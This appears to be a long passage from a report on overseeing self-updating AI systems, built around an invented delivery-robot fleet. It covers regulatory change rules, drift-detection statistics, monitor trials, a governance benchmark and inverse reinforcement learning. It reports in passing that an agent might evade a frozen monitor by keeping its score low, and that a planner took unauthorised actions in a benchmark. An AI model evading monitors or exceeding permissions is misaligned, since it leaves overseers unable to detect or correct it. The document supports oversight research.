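Under the FDA's December 2024 version, a change falls within the plan only if the plan specifies it and the manufacturer carries it out by the plan's own methods, which include performance criteria fixed beforehand. If retraining produces a model that misses those criteria, the manufacturer has deviated from the plan even though the plan mentioned retraining. The same rules apply whether the software updates itself or people update it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk,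 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission under the August 2025 version.

One provision of the law prevents permitted changes from becoming the new standard unnoticed. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan.

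The European Union's AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, which must undergo a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. Such a change requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, contains the current wording.

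For systems that keep learning, a change to the system or its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act but left the definition and the exemption intact. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to netlaw.bg's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

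By analogy, detours around roadworks in the invented fleet would count as a planned change, but a fall in the weight to 0.7 would not, because the record sets a minimum of 0.9. However, both legal tests are easiest to apply when somebody already knows that a change has happened. A manufacturer knows when it releases an update, but a learned weight can shift gradually without any release, so the supervisor has to detect the shift.

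### False alarms and delay

Daily figures vary even when nothing important has changed. Suppose the invented fleet delivers 95% of its parcels on time on average, and the daily figure has a standard deviation (a measure of its ordinary scatter) of one percentage point. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factory production in the 1920s, sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average, in this case at 92% and 98%. A figure outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

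If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. It would almost certainly detect a sudden fall to 86% on the first day. It would take 44 days on average to detect a lasting fall to 94%, because it tests each day separately and most days at that level are still within the limits.

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects small changes sooner by adding up shortfalls from one day to the next:

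S today = max(0, S yesterday + (95 − today's percentage) − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary scatter from building up, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a chosen limit. If the limit is 5 and every day comes in at exactly 94%, S grows by 0.5 a day and exceeds the limit on day 11. A second sum, with the signs reversed, catches rises. The averages below assume that both sums are running:

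| Test | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a fall from 95% to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 370 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | 465 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 4 | 168 | 8 |

Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 shortens the detection delay by about two days but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. The right limit depends partly on the consequences of responding to a false alarm. More data or a better-chosen measure can reduce both delays and false alarms.

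In real fleets, bad weather can last for a week, so neighbouring days resemble each other and false alarms come more often than the table suggests. False alarms also increase with the number of measures, so someone who keeps control charts on 20 independent measures should expect one about every 19 days. Eide and Holt propose setting alarm levels by the average time between false alarms, but they have no operating data to calculate those levels and ask robot operators to supply some.

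### References that update themselves

A supervisor could compare each day with the recent past instead of the approved baseline. This avoids repeated alarms over seasonal changes or a growing city, but it can hide slow drift.

Suppose the invented fleet's on-time share falls by a tenth of a percentage point a day, from 95% to 86% over 90 days, and the control chart's limits are three points either side of its reference. If the reference is fixed at 95%, the underlying share crosses the lower limit after 30 days. If the reference is the average of the previous 30 days, the underlying share is never more than about 1.6 points below it, however long the fall continues, so the chart will signal only when random variation adds enough to the gap. If the fall stops at 86%, the gap closes within a month and 86% becomes the new reference.

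A fixed reference also has a drawback, because when conditions change permanently, it keeps triggering alarms until somebody amends the record. A person must therefore decide whether to accept the new behaviour, and the amendment leaves a record of the change. Eide and Holt would allow a new baseline only after recertification. They would keep the old logs intact and add every confirmed failure to the next set of tests, so that a new baseline could not hide a known problem.

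### A distance between two patterns of behaviour

The supervisor can learn more than the on-time figure shows by comparing how often the robots make each kind of choice. Suppose the invented fleet's routes change as follows:

| | Direct | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| This month | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence summarises the difference in one number. For each pattern, the supervisor multiplies each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average share, then adds the results. Waiting contributes nothing because its share has not changed.

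Reference: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.039

This month: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.034

The divergence is the mean of the two sums, about 0.037 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no choices in common.

Whether a divergence of 0.037 bits is large depends on how many trips it was calculated from. With a well-established reference, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.02 bits in a sample of 20 new trips, but about 0.0004 bits in a sample of 1,000. A result of 0.037 from 1,000 trips would therefore almost certainly reflect a real change.

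The size of the divergence does not measure how much the change matters. If the rate of close passes rose from 2 to 12 in 1,000, the divergence would be only about 0.003 bits, less than a tenth of the figure for the routes. Most people would worry more about the close passes than about the routes. Rare breaches of a constraint therefore need a separate count and alarm.

The divergence also does not identify the cause. It is the same, 0.037, whether roadworks closed the direct route on a fifth of trips or a lower weight on punctuality sent the robots on slower routes that use less energy. The detour share has passed 30%, the level at which the record requires a review, and the reviewers will have to find the cause by other means.

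### A trial of a frozen reference

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, tested a monitor that records an agent's behaviour when it enters service and never updates that record. The monitor's score combines three measurements:

score = 0.40 × (divergence in tool use) + 0.35 × (average risk of the tools used) + 0.25 × (change in delegation depth)

Tool use here means the agent's choice among software functions, such as reading a file or sending a message. Delegation depth is the number of times one agent has passed a task to another. The monitor also smooths the score over time, so a single odd action has little effect.

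In the main simulation, an agent chose among six tools for 300 steps, and Fernandez scripted its behaviour to start drifting after step 50 in one of three ways. When the share of low-risk tools fell steadily from 75% to 15%, the score crossed the alarm level of 0.20 after 206 steps of drift. It crossed that level after 80 steps when delegation depth rose from 1 to 5, and after 208 steps when the mix of tools moved towards riskier ones.

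Fernandez designed the scenarios so that a separate enforcement check for forbidden tools and excessive delegation would not fire, and it never did. A rule check that examines one action at a time cannot detect a change in the mix of permitted actions.

Fernandez also ran a detector that compared the agent with its own recent history. When the share of low-risk tools fell, the detector's score peaked at 0.388, then dropped to 0.270 as the drifted behaviour entered its reference. The on-time arithmetic would predict this decline.

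The trial does not show that the frozen monitor detects drift better. The self-updating detector still finished with the higher score in two of the three scenarios (0.270 against 0.217, and 0.295 against 0.213), although the two scores measure different things and are not directly comparable. The frozen monitor led clearly in the delegation scenario, where the self-updating detector tracked only tool use and so had no data on the main change.

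Two further tests used real software for building agents. In one, the monitor's score crossed a higher alarm level, 0.30, nine steps after the shift. In the other, the score took an average of 126 steps over six runs to reach 0.20. In this second test, a stand-in for a language model chose the tools using probabilities that Fernandez had scripted. The results therefore show that the score rises when an experimenter changes how often an agent uses each tool, but they provide little evidence about drift that a working agent develops by itself.

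The guarantee of eventual detection holds only if the opening steps represent what the owners approved, the reference stays fixed, and behaviour changes gradually. An agent that tried to keep its score low might evade the monitor.

Fernandez reports no false-alarm rate, which makes the delays hard to judge. In the scenario with fewer low-risk tools, the first 50 steps already scored 0.15, which looks close to the alarm level of 0.20. This is partly because the second term measures how risky the tools are, not how much that risk has changed.

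### Testing whether robots stay within their permissions

A baseline is of little use if a robot ignores its permissions or leaves no record of what it did. *EmbodiedGovBench* defines tests of whether a robot uses only authorised abilities, follows its rules when its sensors or timing degrade, and recovers from failures without breaking those rules. The tests also cover whether its rules still work in a new setting, whether it rechecks its plans after a software upgrade, whether it obeys a human override, and whether its logs show who authorised each action.

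In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it cannot see. It is able to open a cabinet, but needs a supervisor's approval because the cabinet holds fragile items. Opening the cabinet without asking would complete the task but fail the test, so the robot has to ask first to succeed at both.

The benchmark tested four planning systems in 125 simulated household scenarios. A planner that aimed only at completing tasks succeeded in 89.6% of them but scored 0.58 out of 1 for governance. With added permission checks, monitoring and logging, the same planner scored 0.94, but its task success fell to 69.6%. In the scenarios about restricted abilities, unauthorised uses made up 34% of the planner's actions without these additions and none with them. After a mid-task upgrade, the planner detected the new version in 40% of cases without the additions and in all cases with them.

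The second planner's lead is unsurprising, since the researchers gave it components for the things the benchmark measures. Even this planner did not get a perfect result, because some scenarios contained conflicting rules that no action could satisfy. The researchers did not run the tests of whether rules still work in a new setting.

The benchmark checks permissions, logs and responses to people, but not the weights a robot uses to make choices. In the hypothetical fleet, a robot whose weight on punctuality had fallen to 0.7 could pass every test if it kept its distance from pedestrians, obeyed its supervisor and logged its trips.

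## Separating the effect of the environment from the effect of the system

An alarm can show that deliveries are getting worse, but the supervisor of the invented fleet still has to work out why. On-time deliveries have fallen from 95% to 86% since the roadworks began. Some of that drop may come from the roadworks and some from the policy, which kept learning. The company's ordinary trip records are enough for a rough first estimate of how much each contributed.

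### A harder mix of trips

Suppose the company sorts its trips by whether the direct route from shop to customer was clear or obstructed that day. Before the roadworks, 90% of trips had a clear route. The robots were on time for 97% of those and for 77% of the trips with an obstructed route:

0.90 × 97 + 0.10 × 77 = 95.0

The roadworks cut the share of clear routes to 60%. If the robots had kept their old on-time rates for each kind of trip, the total would have been:

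0.60 × 97 + 0.40 × 77 = 89.0

The changed mix therefore explains 6 of the 9 points. The general formula adds up two effects over all kinds of trip:

change in performance = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate)

The first sum is the effect of a changed mix of inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. The second is the effect of changed outcomes for the same inputs, which is called outcome shift. For the fleet, the sums are −6 and −3.

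The remaining 3 points could be due to the policy, but the typical obstruction may also have become worse, since "obstructed" covers anything from a few cones to a dug-up junction. The total would be 86% if the on-time rate on obstructed routes fell from 77% to 69.5% while clear routes stayed at 97%, or if clear routes fell to 92% while obstructed routes stayed at 77%. Lateness on clear routes would give more reason to suspect the policy, since roadworks elsewhere are a less obvious cause, although diverted pedestrians might be crowding those streets.

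The result also depends on how the company sorts the trips. It sorted them by whether the direct route was clear, which the policy cannot influence. If it had sorted them by the route each robot actually took, a policy that had started choosing obstructed streets more often would have changed the mix of trips, and the calculation would have wrongly attributed the effect of that change to the environment.

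### From income gaps to prediction models

Economists have made this kind of calculation since the 1970s. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) relates it to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides an income gap between two groups into two parts. One part comes from differences in characteristics such as schooling, and the other from differences in earnings between people with the same characteristics.

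Machine-learning researchers use the method to find out why a prediction model does worse in a new place or period. Their models often take dozens of inputs, so few cases match exactly, and several things may change at once.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divided the model's loss in performance among the processes that generate the data, such as the spread of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age. They reweighted old cases to estimate how the model would perform if only some of these processes had changed. The effect of one change can depend on which others have already happened, so they averaged it over every possible order, an average known in game theory as the Shapley value.

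One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the training data, so age should have contributed to the increase in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age, and adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of performance by 36.6%. For a model that detects tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to differences in the images rather than to a change in how the images relate to the diagnosis.

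To use this method, an investigator must already know which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different causes produce exactly the same loss, and point out that observational data cannot in general show the direction of causation.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, need no causal diagram, but they compare outcomes only for inputs that are common in both settings. A street layout that did not exist last month has no old on-time rate to compare with. Their method trains a classifier to guess which setting each case came from and gives most weight to cases that it cannot place confidently. It then divides the loss into three terms:

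change in loss = (more of the harder shared cases) + (different outcomes for shared cases) + (cases rare or absent before)

In their main example, a model that predicted whether people had jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to different outcomes for similar people. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they included education, a new model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

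An unrecorded difference between the two states' populations was enough to shift the outcomes, even though the original model had not changed. In the invented fleet, the severity of each obstruction could be the unrecorded difference, as education was between the states. The 3 unexplained points would then shrink if the company began to record severity.

Feng and colleagues then estimated how much each variable contributes, without requiring a causal diagram. Such methods generally need large datasets, as several of the same researchers acknowledged a year later in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced a framework called SHIFT, which replaces the estimates with yes-or-no tests that work with less data.

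SHIFT first tests whether any sizeable group of cases has suffered an unacceptable loss, because a small average loss can hide a large one in part of the population. Users decide beforehand the minimum group size and loss that matter to them. The software searches one part of the data for the worst-affected group and uses the rest to test whether that group's loss is real. If it is, further tests check whether a change in a few variables could account for it.

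Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average when they moved the model from Nebraska to Louisiana, but by 19.4% in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. The tests suggested that demographic variables contributed to the drop. After an update limited to that group and those variables, the model scored 74.8 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 73.0 after retraining on everything. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the advantage may be due to chance.

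Their second case was a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. SHIFT flagged the count of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both the changed mix and the changed outcomes. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this count from their records in different ways. After they corrected the discrepancy, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

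SHIFT can still miss real problems. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a changed outcome in one group in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two rival methods. People also need to check its list of possible causes, because a variable stays on the list unless the data rule it out. With little data, many variables may remain.

All these methods are designed to explain why a fixed model performs differently in two settings. But the fleet's policy kept learning, so the change in punctuality combines any effect of that learning with the effect of worse obstructions. Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

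### Running the old policy on the new streets

If the company has kept last month's policy, it can separate these effects by replay, which means running a stored version of the policy on recorded or simulated conditions to see what it would have done. Two policies and two sets of conditions make four combinations. For the invented fleet, suppose the on-time figures are:

| | Old conditions | New conditions |
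|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 95% | 88% |
| New policy | 94.5% | 86% |

The old policy scores 88% on the new streets, 1 point below the 89% predicted from the mix alone, so obstructed routes have become somewhat harder even for an unchanged policy. The other 2 of the 3 unexplained points appear only with the new policy.

It might seem to follow that the environment cost 7 points and the policy 2. But the supervisor could equally well change the policy first and the streets afterwards, and would then get a different answer:

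| Order of comparison | Due to environment | Due to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change first | 95 − 88 = 7 | 88 − 86 = 2 |
| Policy changes first | 94.5 − 86 = 8.5 | 95 − 94.5 = 0.5 |
| Average of both orders | 7.75 | 1.25 |

The two orders disagree because the new policy loses only half a point on the old streets but 2 points on the new ones. The extra 1.5 points come from the combination of new policy and new streets, and no calculation can assign them wholly to one or the other. The average, again the Shapley value, splits them equally by convention. It is a fair summary of the past month, but a supervisor who wants to know what last month's policy would achieve today needs the 2-point difference on the new streets.

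A difference of 2 points could also be due to chance. If each policy ran on its own sample of 1,000 independent trips, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. Running both policies on the same 1,000 trips usually gives a more precise estimate, because only the trips on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose the new policy alone is late on 30 trips and the old policy alone on 10. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

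### What a replay needs

The company needs a complete copy of each version of the system: to reproduce last month's routing policy, it needs that month's maps and settings as well as the stored neural network. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with records from practitioners and concluded that many apparent failures of a model begin elsewhere in the system, for example in its memory, permissions or supply of information.

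The logs must also be detailed enough to rebuild the conditions. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which turns records of coding agents' work into tests, uses other agents to reconstruct the original agent's files and software. It then repeats every recorded tool call and compares the results with the originals. Where they differ, it repairs the reconstruction and tries again. The fleet's company could make a similar check by replaying the two combinations that actually ran, the old policy on the old streets and the new policy on the new streets. If the replay does not come close to 95% for the first and 86% for the second, the company should not trust its results for the other two combinations.

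A simulator can introduce its own errors. *RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based driving planner in simulations that differed only in how another vehicle was rendered. The planner's results changed with the rendering method, so an apparent planning failure could be a rendering error.

The two effects are harder to separate when the system's actions change its environment. *InvEvolve* (2026) tests inventory rules that a company never used by replaying them on the company's recorded history. Even there, the paper cautions that the rules may perform differently in deployment. A robot on a busy pavement affects what happens next much more directly. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed. If the car slows in a replay, the pedestrian still keeps walking, as recorded.

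*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replaying recorded traffic produced many collisions once the automated vehicle left its original path. Simulated road users that learned to react reduced the collisions considerably, but those that imitated the records more closely did not always react better. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that recorded traffic is realistic but does not respond to the vehicle, while simulated traffic that does respond may behave unrealistically. For the fleet, a replay is therefore less reliable the more the old and new policies differ on a trip.

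The system may also have helped create the "new conditions". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes external changes, such as an ageing population, from changes that a deployed model causes, as when a system for prioritising patients alters who arrives at the hospital. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that an ordinary drift detector cannot distinguish the two, and proposes one designed to detect a model's influence. In the invented city, the new policy might send so many robots down one side street that they delay each other. The logs would record a congested street, and the replay would count the congestion as an effect of the environment.

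A live trial doesn't need the simulator. The company could run the old policy on a randomly chosen half of the robots for a week. But because all the robots share the streets, those running the new policy could still delay the others.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers who build their own test environment can control what changes and when. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use ordinary software, where a record may change after the agent has read it. If the agent then fails, the cause may be the agent itself, a planned change that did not happen as intended, or a mistake by the grader.

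In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed after the agent had seen it. The researchers ran each of 16 tasks under three conditions that differed only in what appeared before the agent confirmed the booking. The agent succeeded in none of the tasks when nothing extra appeared, in 2 when it saw a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 when it saw the current location. The agent was able to do the tasks, but it usually failed because it acted on old information, even though the current record was available throughout.

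The pattern was different when agents approved insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. Opus 5 checked the limit again without prompting and succeeded in all 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 without help and in 9 of 10 when the current limit appeared on the screen, although this gain was not significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, but the clinic instructions had no equivalent, so the two tasks are not a fair comparison.

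EnvOS also includes two kinds of control run. In one, an irrelevant record changes at the same moment, and in the other nothing changes. A failure in either would suggest that the agent or the test had a problem unrelated to the planned change. The researchers decided whether each run was valid before scoring it, so that a missing screen would not count as the agent's mistake. When they tested the grading on deliberately corrupted records, it accepted none of the 26 in one set but missed 14 of the 39 in another, so some invalid runs could still pass as valid.

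The relevant record changed in all three main conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of displaying information, not the effect of the change itself. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) measures the effect of a change in a robot's surroundings. It runs the same robot policy twice on each task, repeating the same actions up to a chosen moment, and changes the surroundings in only one run. The difference in success rates is the effect of the change on that policy.

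The fleet's supervisor could apply the idea from EnvOS by giving the current policy an accurate list of closed streets and changing nothing else. If punctuality recovered, outdated information would explain the lateness better than a changed objective would.

### Shifts in what drives the decisions

Results can stay the same while the reasons behind a system's decisions change. Feature attribution methods assign each input a share of the credit for an output, and *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring those shares. The method calculates attributions for a fixed model on old and new data, then trains a second model to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs are affecting the first model in the same way as before.

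In a simulated test, two inputs each kept the same distribution but became slightly correlated with each other. Checking each input separately revealed no change, but the attributions clearly changed. The method is also unaffected by changes in inputs the model does not use. A shift in attributions is not necessarily harmful, though. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that adds two inputs. If the inputs swap ranges, the attributions change but the distribution of the predictions does not.

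Because their model is fixed, any shift must come from the data. With a learning policy, it could come from either side, as the formula for a simple linear model makes clear:

attribution = weight × (value − average value)

Suppose the invented routing policy evaluates a trip that would arrive 5 minutes later than average. At the approved weight of 1, lateness adds 5 to the trip's cost. If that contribution falls to 3.5, the weight may have dropped to 0.7, or the trip may now be only 3.5 minutes later than average. The supervisor can find out which by calculating attributions for the old and new policies on the same trips with the same average, so that any difference comes from the policies. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) explains only how the data have changed, so it addresses the effect of the environment.

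### When the measure itself changes

The emergency-visit count in the SHIFT study changed because of how a hospital extracted its data. Changes in how data is recorded can also affect the fleet's performance figure. Suppose the app used to record a delivery when the robot arrived and now records it when the customer opens the lid. The recorded on-time rate would fall even if the streets and the policy were unchanged. The supervisor can check for this by rescoring last month's trips under the current rule. If the rate is 92% instead of 95%, the new rule accounts for 3 of the 9 lost points.

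Such changes are harder to notice when a language model does the scoring, as is common for systems that produce text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared several AI judges on the same answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set of difficult comparisons, while successive versions of another judge, MiniMax, brought no reliable gain. The newest MiniMax version still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A new judge can therefore change a system's score even when the system's answers stay the same.

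*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a changed judge from a changed system. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of examples, and the current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. The system under test does not affect these examples, so only a change in the judge can alter their scores. One statistical test monitors the fixed examples and another monitors the system's new output. If the test on the fixed examples raises an alarm before the other test does, or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

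Li tested this method on two real changes of judge. It correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a silent change of model version, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring instruction that had also distorted the main monitor. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method works only if the test on the fixed examples reacts quickly enough. It is also designed to identify the judge as the cause whenever both tests raise an alarm within the set period, so it could miss a simultaneous decline in the system.

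Fixed examples can also become unrepresentative. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases, because a judge that still handles the old examples well may be unreliable on the patients a hospital sees now. They cite an audit of three AI systems that write medical notes, in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

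### A changed policy may still be legitimate

Even a perfect replay would show only that the policy changed and that the change affected punctuality. In the earlier example of the invented fleet, roadworks raised the energy needed to go fast on one trip from 10 units to 12, so going slowly and arriving late now scored better than going fast at the approved weight.

Last month's policy is still based on the fast trip using 10 units, so a robot following it goes fast and arrives on time. The new policy has learned the higher figure, so the robot goes slowly and arrives late. The replay correctly attributes the lateness to the new policy, yet the new policy serves the approved objective better than the old one. Restoring the old policy would improve the on-time figure but raise the cost that the company asked the robots to minimise.

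The supervisor should also count close passes in all four combinations, because punctuality figures would not reveal a policy that had learned to squeeze past pedestrians.

A policy whose weight on lateness had fallen to 0.7 would also choose the slow trip, and a replay of that trip would give it the same score as a policy that had kept the approved weight. To tell the two policies apart, the supervisor has to find trips on which their weights lead to different choices.

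## Inferring the system's objective from its behaviour

Each choice a robot makes limits the possible values of w, the weight it gives to lateness. In the invented fleet, cost is w × (minutes late) + (energy used), so a robot should go slowly only when each minute of lateness saves more than w units of energy. Before the roadworks, going slowly on the example trip would have saved 4 units for 5 minutes of lateness, or 0.8 per minute. The robot went fast, so w must have been above 0.8. With the roadworks in place, going slowly saved 6 units for the same 5 minutes, or 1.2 per minute. The robot went slowly, so w must have been below 1.2. If w did not change between the two trips, it was between 0.8 and 1.2.

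Inverse reinforcement learning takes a system's behaviour and infers a reward function, which expresses the objective in numbers, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, turning a reward function into a policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the inverse method with a branch of econometrics that infers people's preferences from their choices. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and safety. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

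A supervisor who infers the robots' objective can use it to predict what they will do on streets they have never used, whereas a record of their routes goes out of date when a street closes. The supervisor can also compare the inferred objective with the approved one.

### Many objectives for one behaviour

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a small maze. From every starting point, it takes a shortest path to a square marked x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Both objectives fit everything the agent does in this maze, so watching it for longer will not help to tell them apart, but moving the walls does. In one new maze, the agent's behaviour shows that y has value. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is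 at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Better experiments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but another kind always remains. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the system's choices. For the fleet, only the ratio of the weights matters, so lowering the weight on punctuality is equivalent to raising the weight on energy. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may do anything.

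Amin and Singh proved that experimenters who can freely redesign the environment need few experiments to infer an agent's objective. The experimenters first offer the agent choices between pairs of squares to find the ones it values most and least. Then, for each other square, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, adjusting the odds until the agent's choice flips. One environment can hold many of these choices, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

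Real experimenters have less freedom, and in a further test the researchers could only move walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 points on some square. Repeated experiments worked better when the researchers chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

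### Two agents with the same reward

A robot may turn into a street because it values that street or because it values the place the street leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity this creates. They assumed an agent that chooses with some randomness but takes better actions more often. For any such policy, an observer can pick an arbitrary number v for each state (each situation the agent can be in) and obtain a reward function that explains the policy perfectly:

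reward = λ × log(chance of the action) + v(this state) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, and γ, the discount factor, measures how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent probabilities, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data of the same kind will not determine them.

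Observing a second agent with the same reward function can help identify that function. Cao and colleagues showed that if the two agents' actions have different enough effects, or the agents discount the future differently enough, at most one reward function explains both agents, apart from an added constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed that researchers can check whether the difference is great enough by calculating the rank of a matrix. They caution that small errors in estimating the effects of actions can make this check misleading.

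Rolland and colleagues also proved that if the environment includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, observing any number of agents will not identify the reward completely. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A robot given a bonus for dry days would make the same choices as one without it, because it cannot stop the rain.

The suggested remedy is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few named features. For the fleet, these might be lateness, energy and closeness to pedestrians. This makes the weights easier to find and interpret, but if the robots have begun to pursue something not on the list, the method will still explain their behaviour in terms of the listed features.

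### Wrong assumptions about the agent

To infer an agent's objective from its choices, an observer has to assume how the agent chooses and what situation it faces. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed three standard assumptions about how an agent chooses: it always takes the best action, it takes better actions more often, or it maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Under all three, several rewards can fit the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as people use the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment.

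Skalse and Abate found that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

Roadworks can easily cause this error because they change the results of the robots' actions. Suppose the fast trip now uses 12 units of energy, but the supervisor's data still shows 10. If the robot goes slowly, the supervisor concludes that the robot's weight is below 0.8, outside the approved range of 0.9 to 1.1. With the right figure, the same choice shows only that the weight is below 1.2, so the false alarm comes entirely from the outdated data. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, makes the general point that when the observer leaves something out, the inferred reward can absorb the agent's beliefs or constraints.

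Assumptions about randomness matter too. Suppose the robot takes the slow trip on 73% of its runs through the roadworks. Under the second standard assumption,

log(chance of slow ÷ chance of fast) = β × (cost of fast − cost of slow)

where a higher β means a more consistent robot. The left side is about 1. If β is 1, the slow trip must be 1 unit cheaper, which gives w = 1.0, the approved weight. If β is 0.4, it must be 2.5 units cheaper, which gives w = 0.7. One kind of trip cannot settle which is right, but a second kind can. On the trip as it was before the roadworks, the first robot would go slowly 27% of the time and the second 55%.

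### When the objective itself may have changed

All these ways of combining observations assume that the reward stayed the same, which a supervisor who suspects drift cannot take for granted. Amin and Singh's agent keeps one reward through every maze, and Cao and colleagues' two agents share a reward.

The range of 0.8 to 1.2 at the start of this section could be wrong because it combines a trip from before the roadworks with one from after. If the weight was 1 on the first trip and 0.7 on the second, the robot would have made the same two choices, and the supervisor would have calculated a range that includes the approved weight but excludes the robot's current one.

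It is safer to treat a constant objective as a hypothesis and look for choices that contradict it. Suppose that after the roadworks begin, a robot goes slowly on a trip where this saves only 3.5 units and takes 5 minutes longer. Its weight must now be below 0.7, but earlier it was above 0.8, so no single weight fits both choices. The supervisor can use Cao and colleagues' result in the same way, by treating last month's policy and this month's as two agents. If no reward function explains both, either the objective has changed or one of the assumptions is wrong. Finding one that does is weaker evidence that the objective is constant, because some changes of objective will still leave a reward function that fits.

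Economists have a similar test that checks whether a single set of preferences could explain all of a shopper's purchases at varying prices and budgets. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, extended it to estimate when preferences changed while prices and budgets were also changing. This is close to the supervisor's problem, but they had to assume a single change of a simple form, partly because any data would pass a looser test. They also point out that measurement errors can make a consistent agent fail the test.

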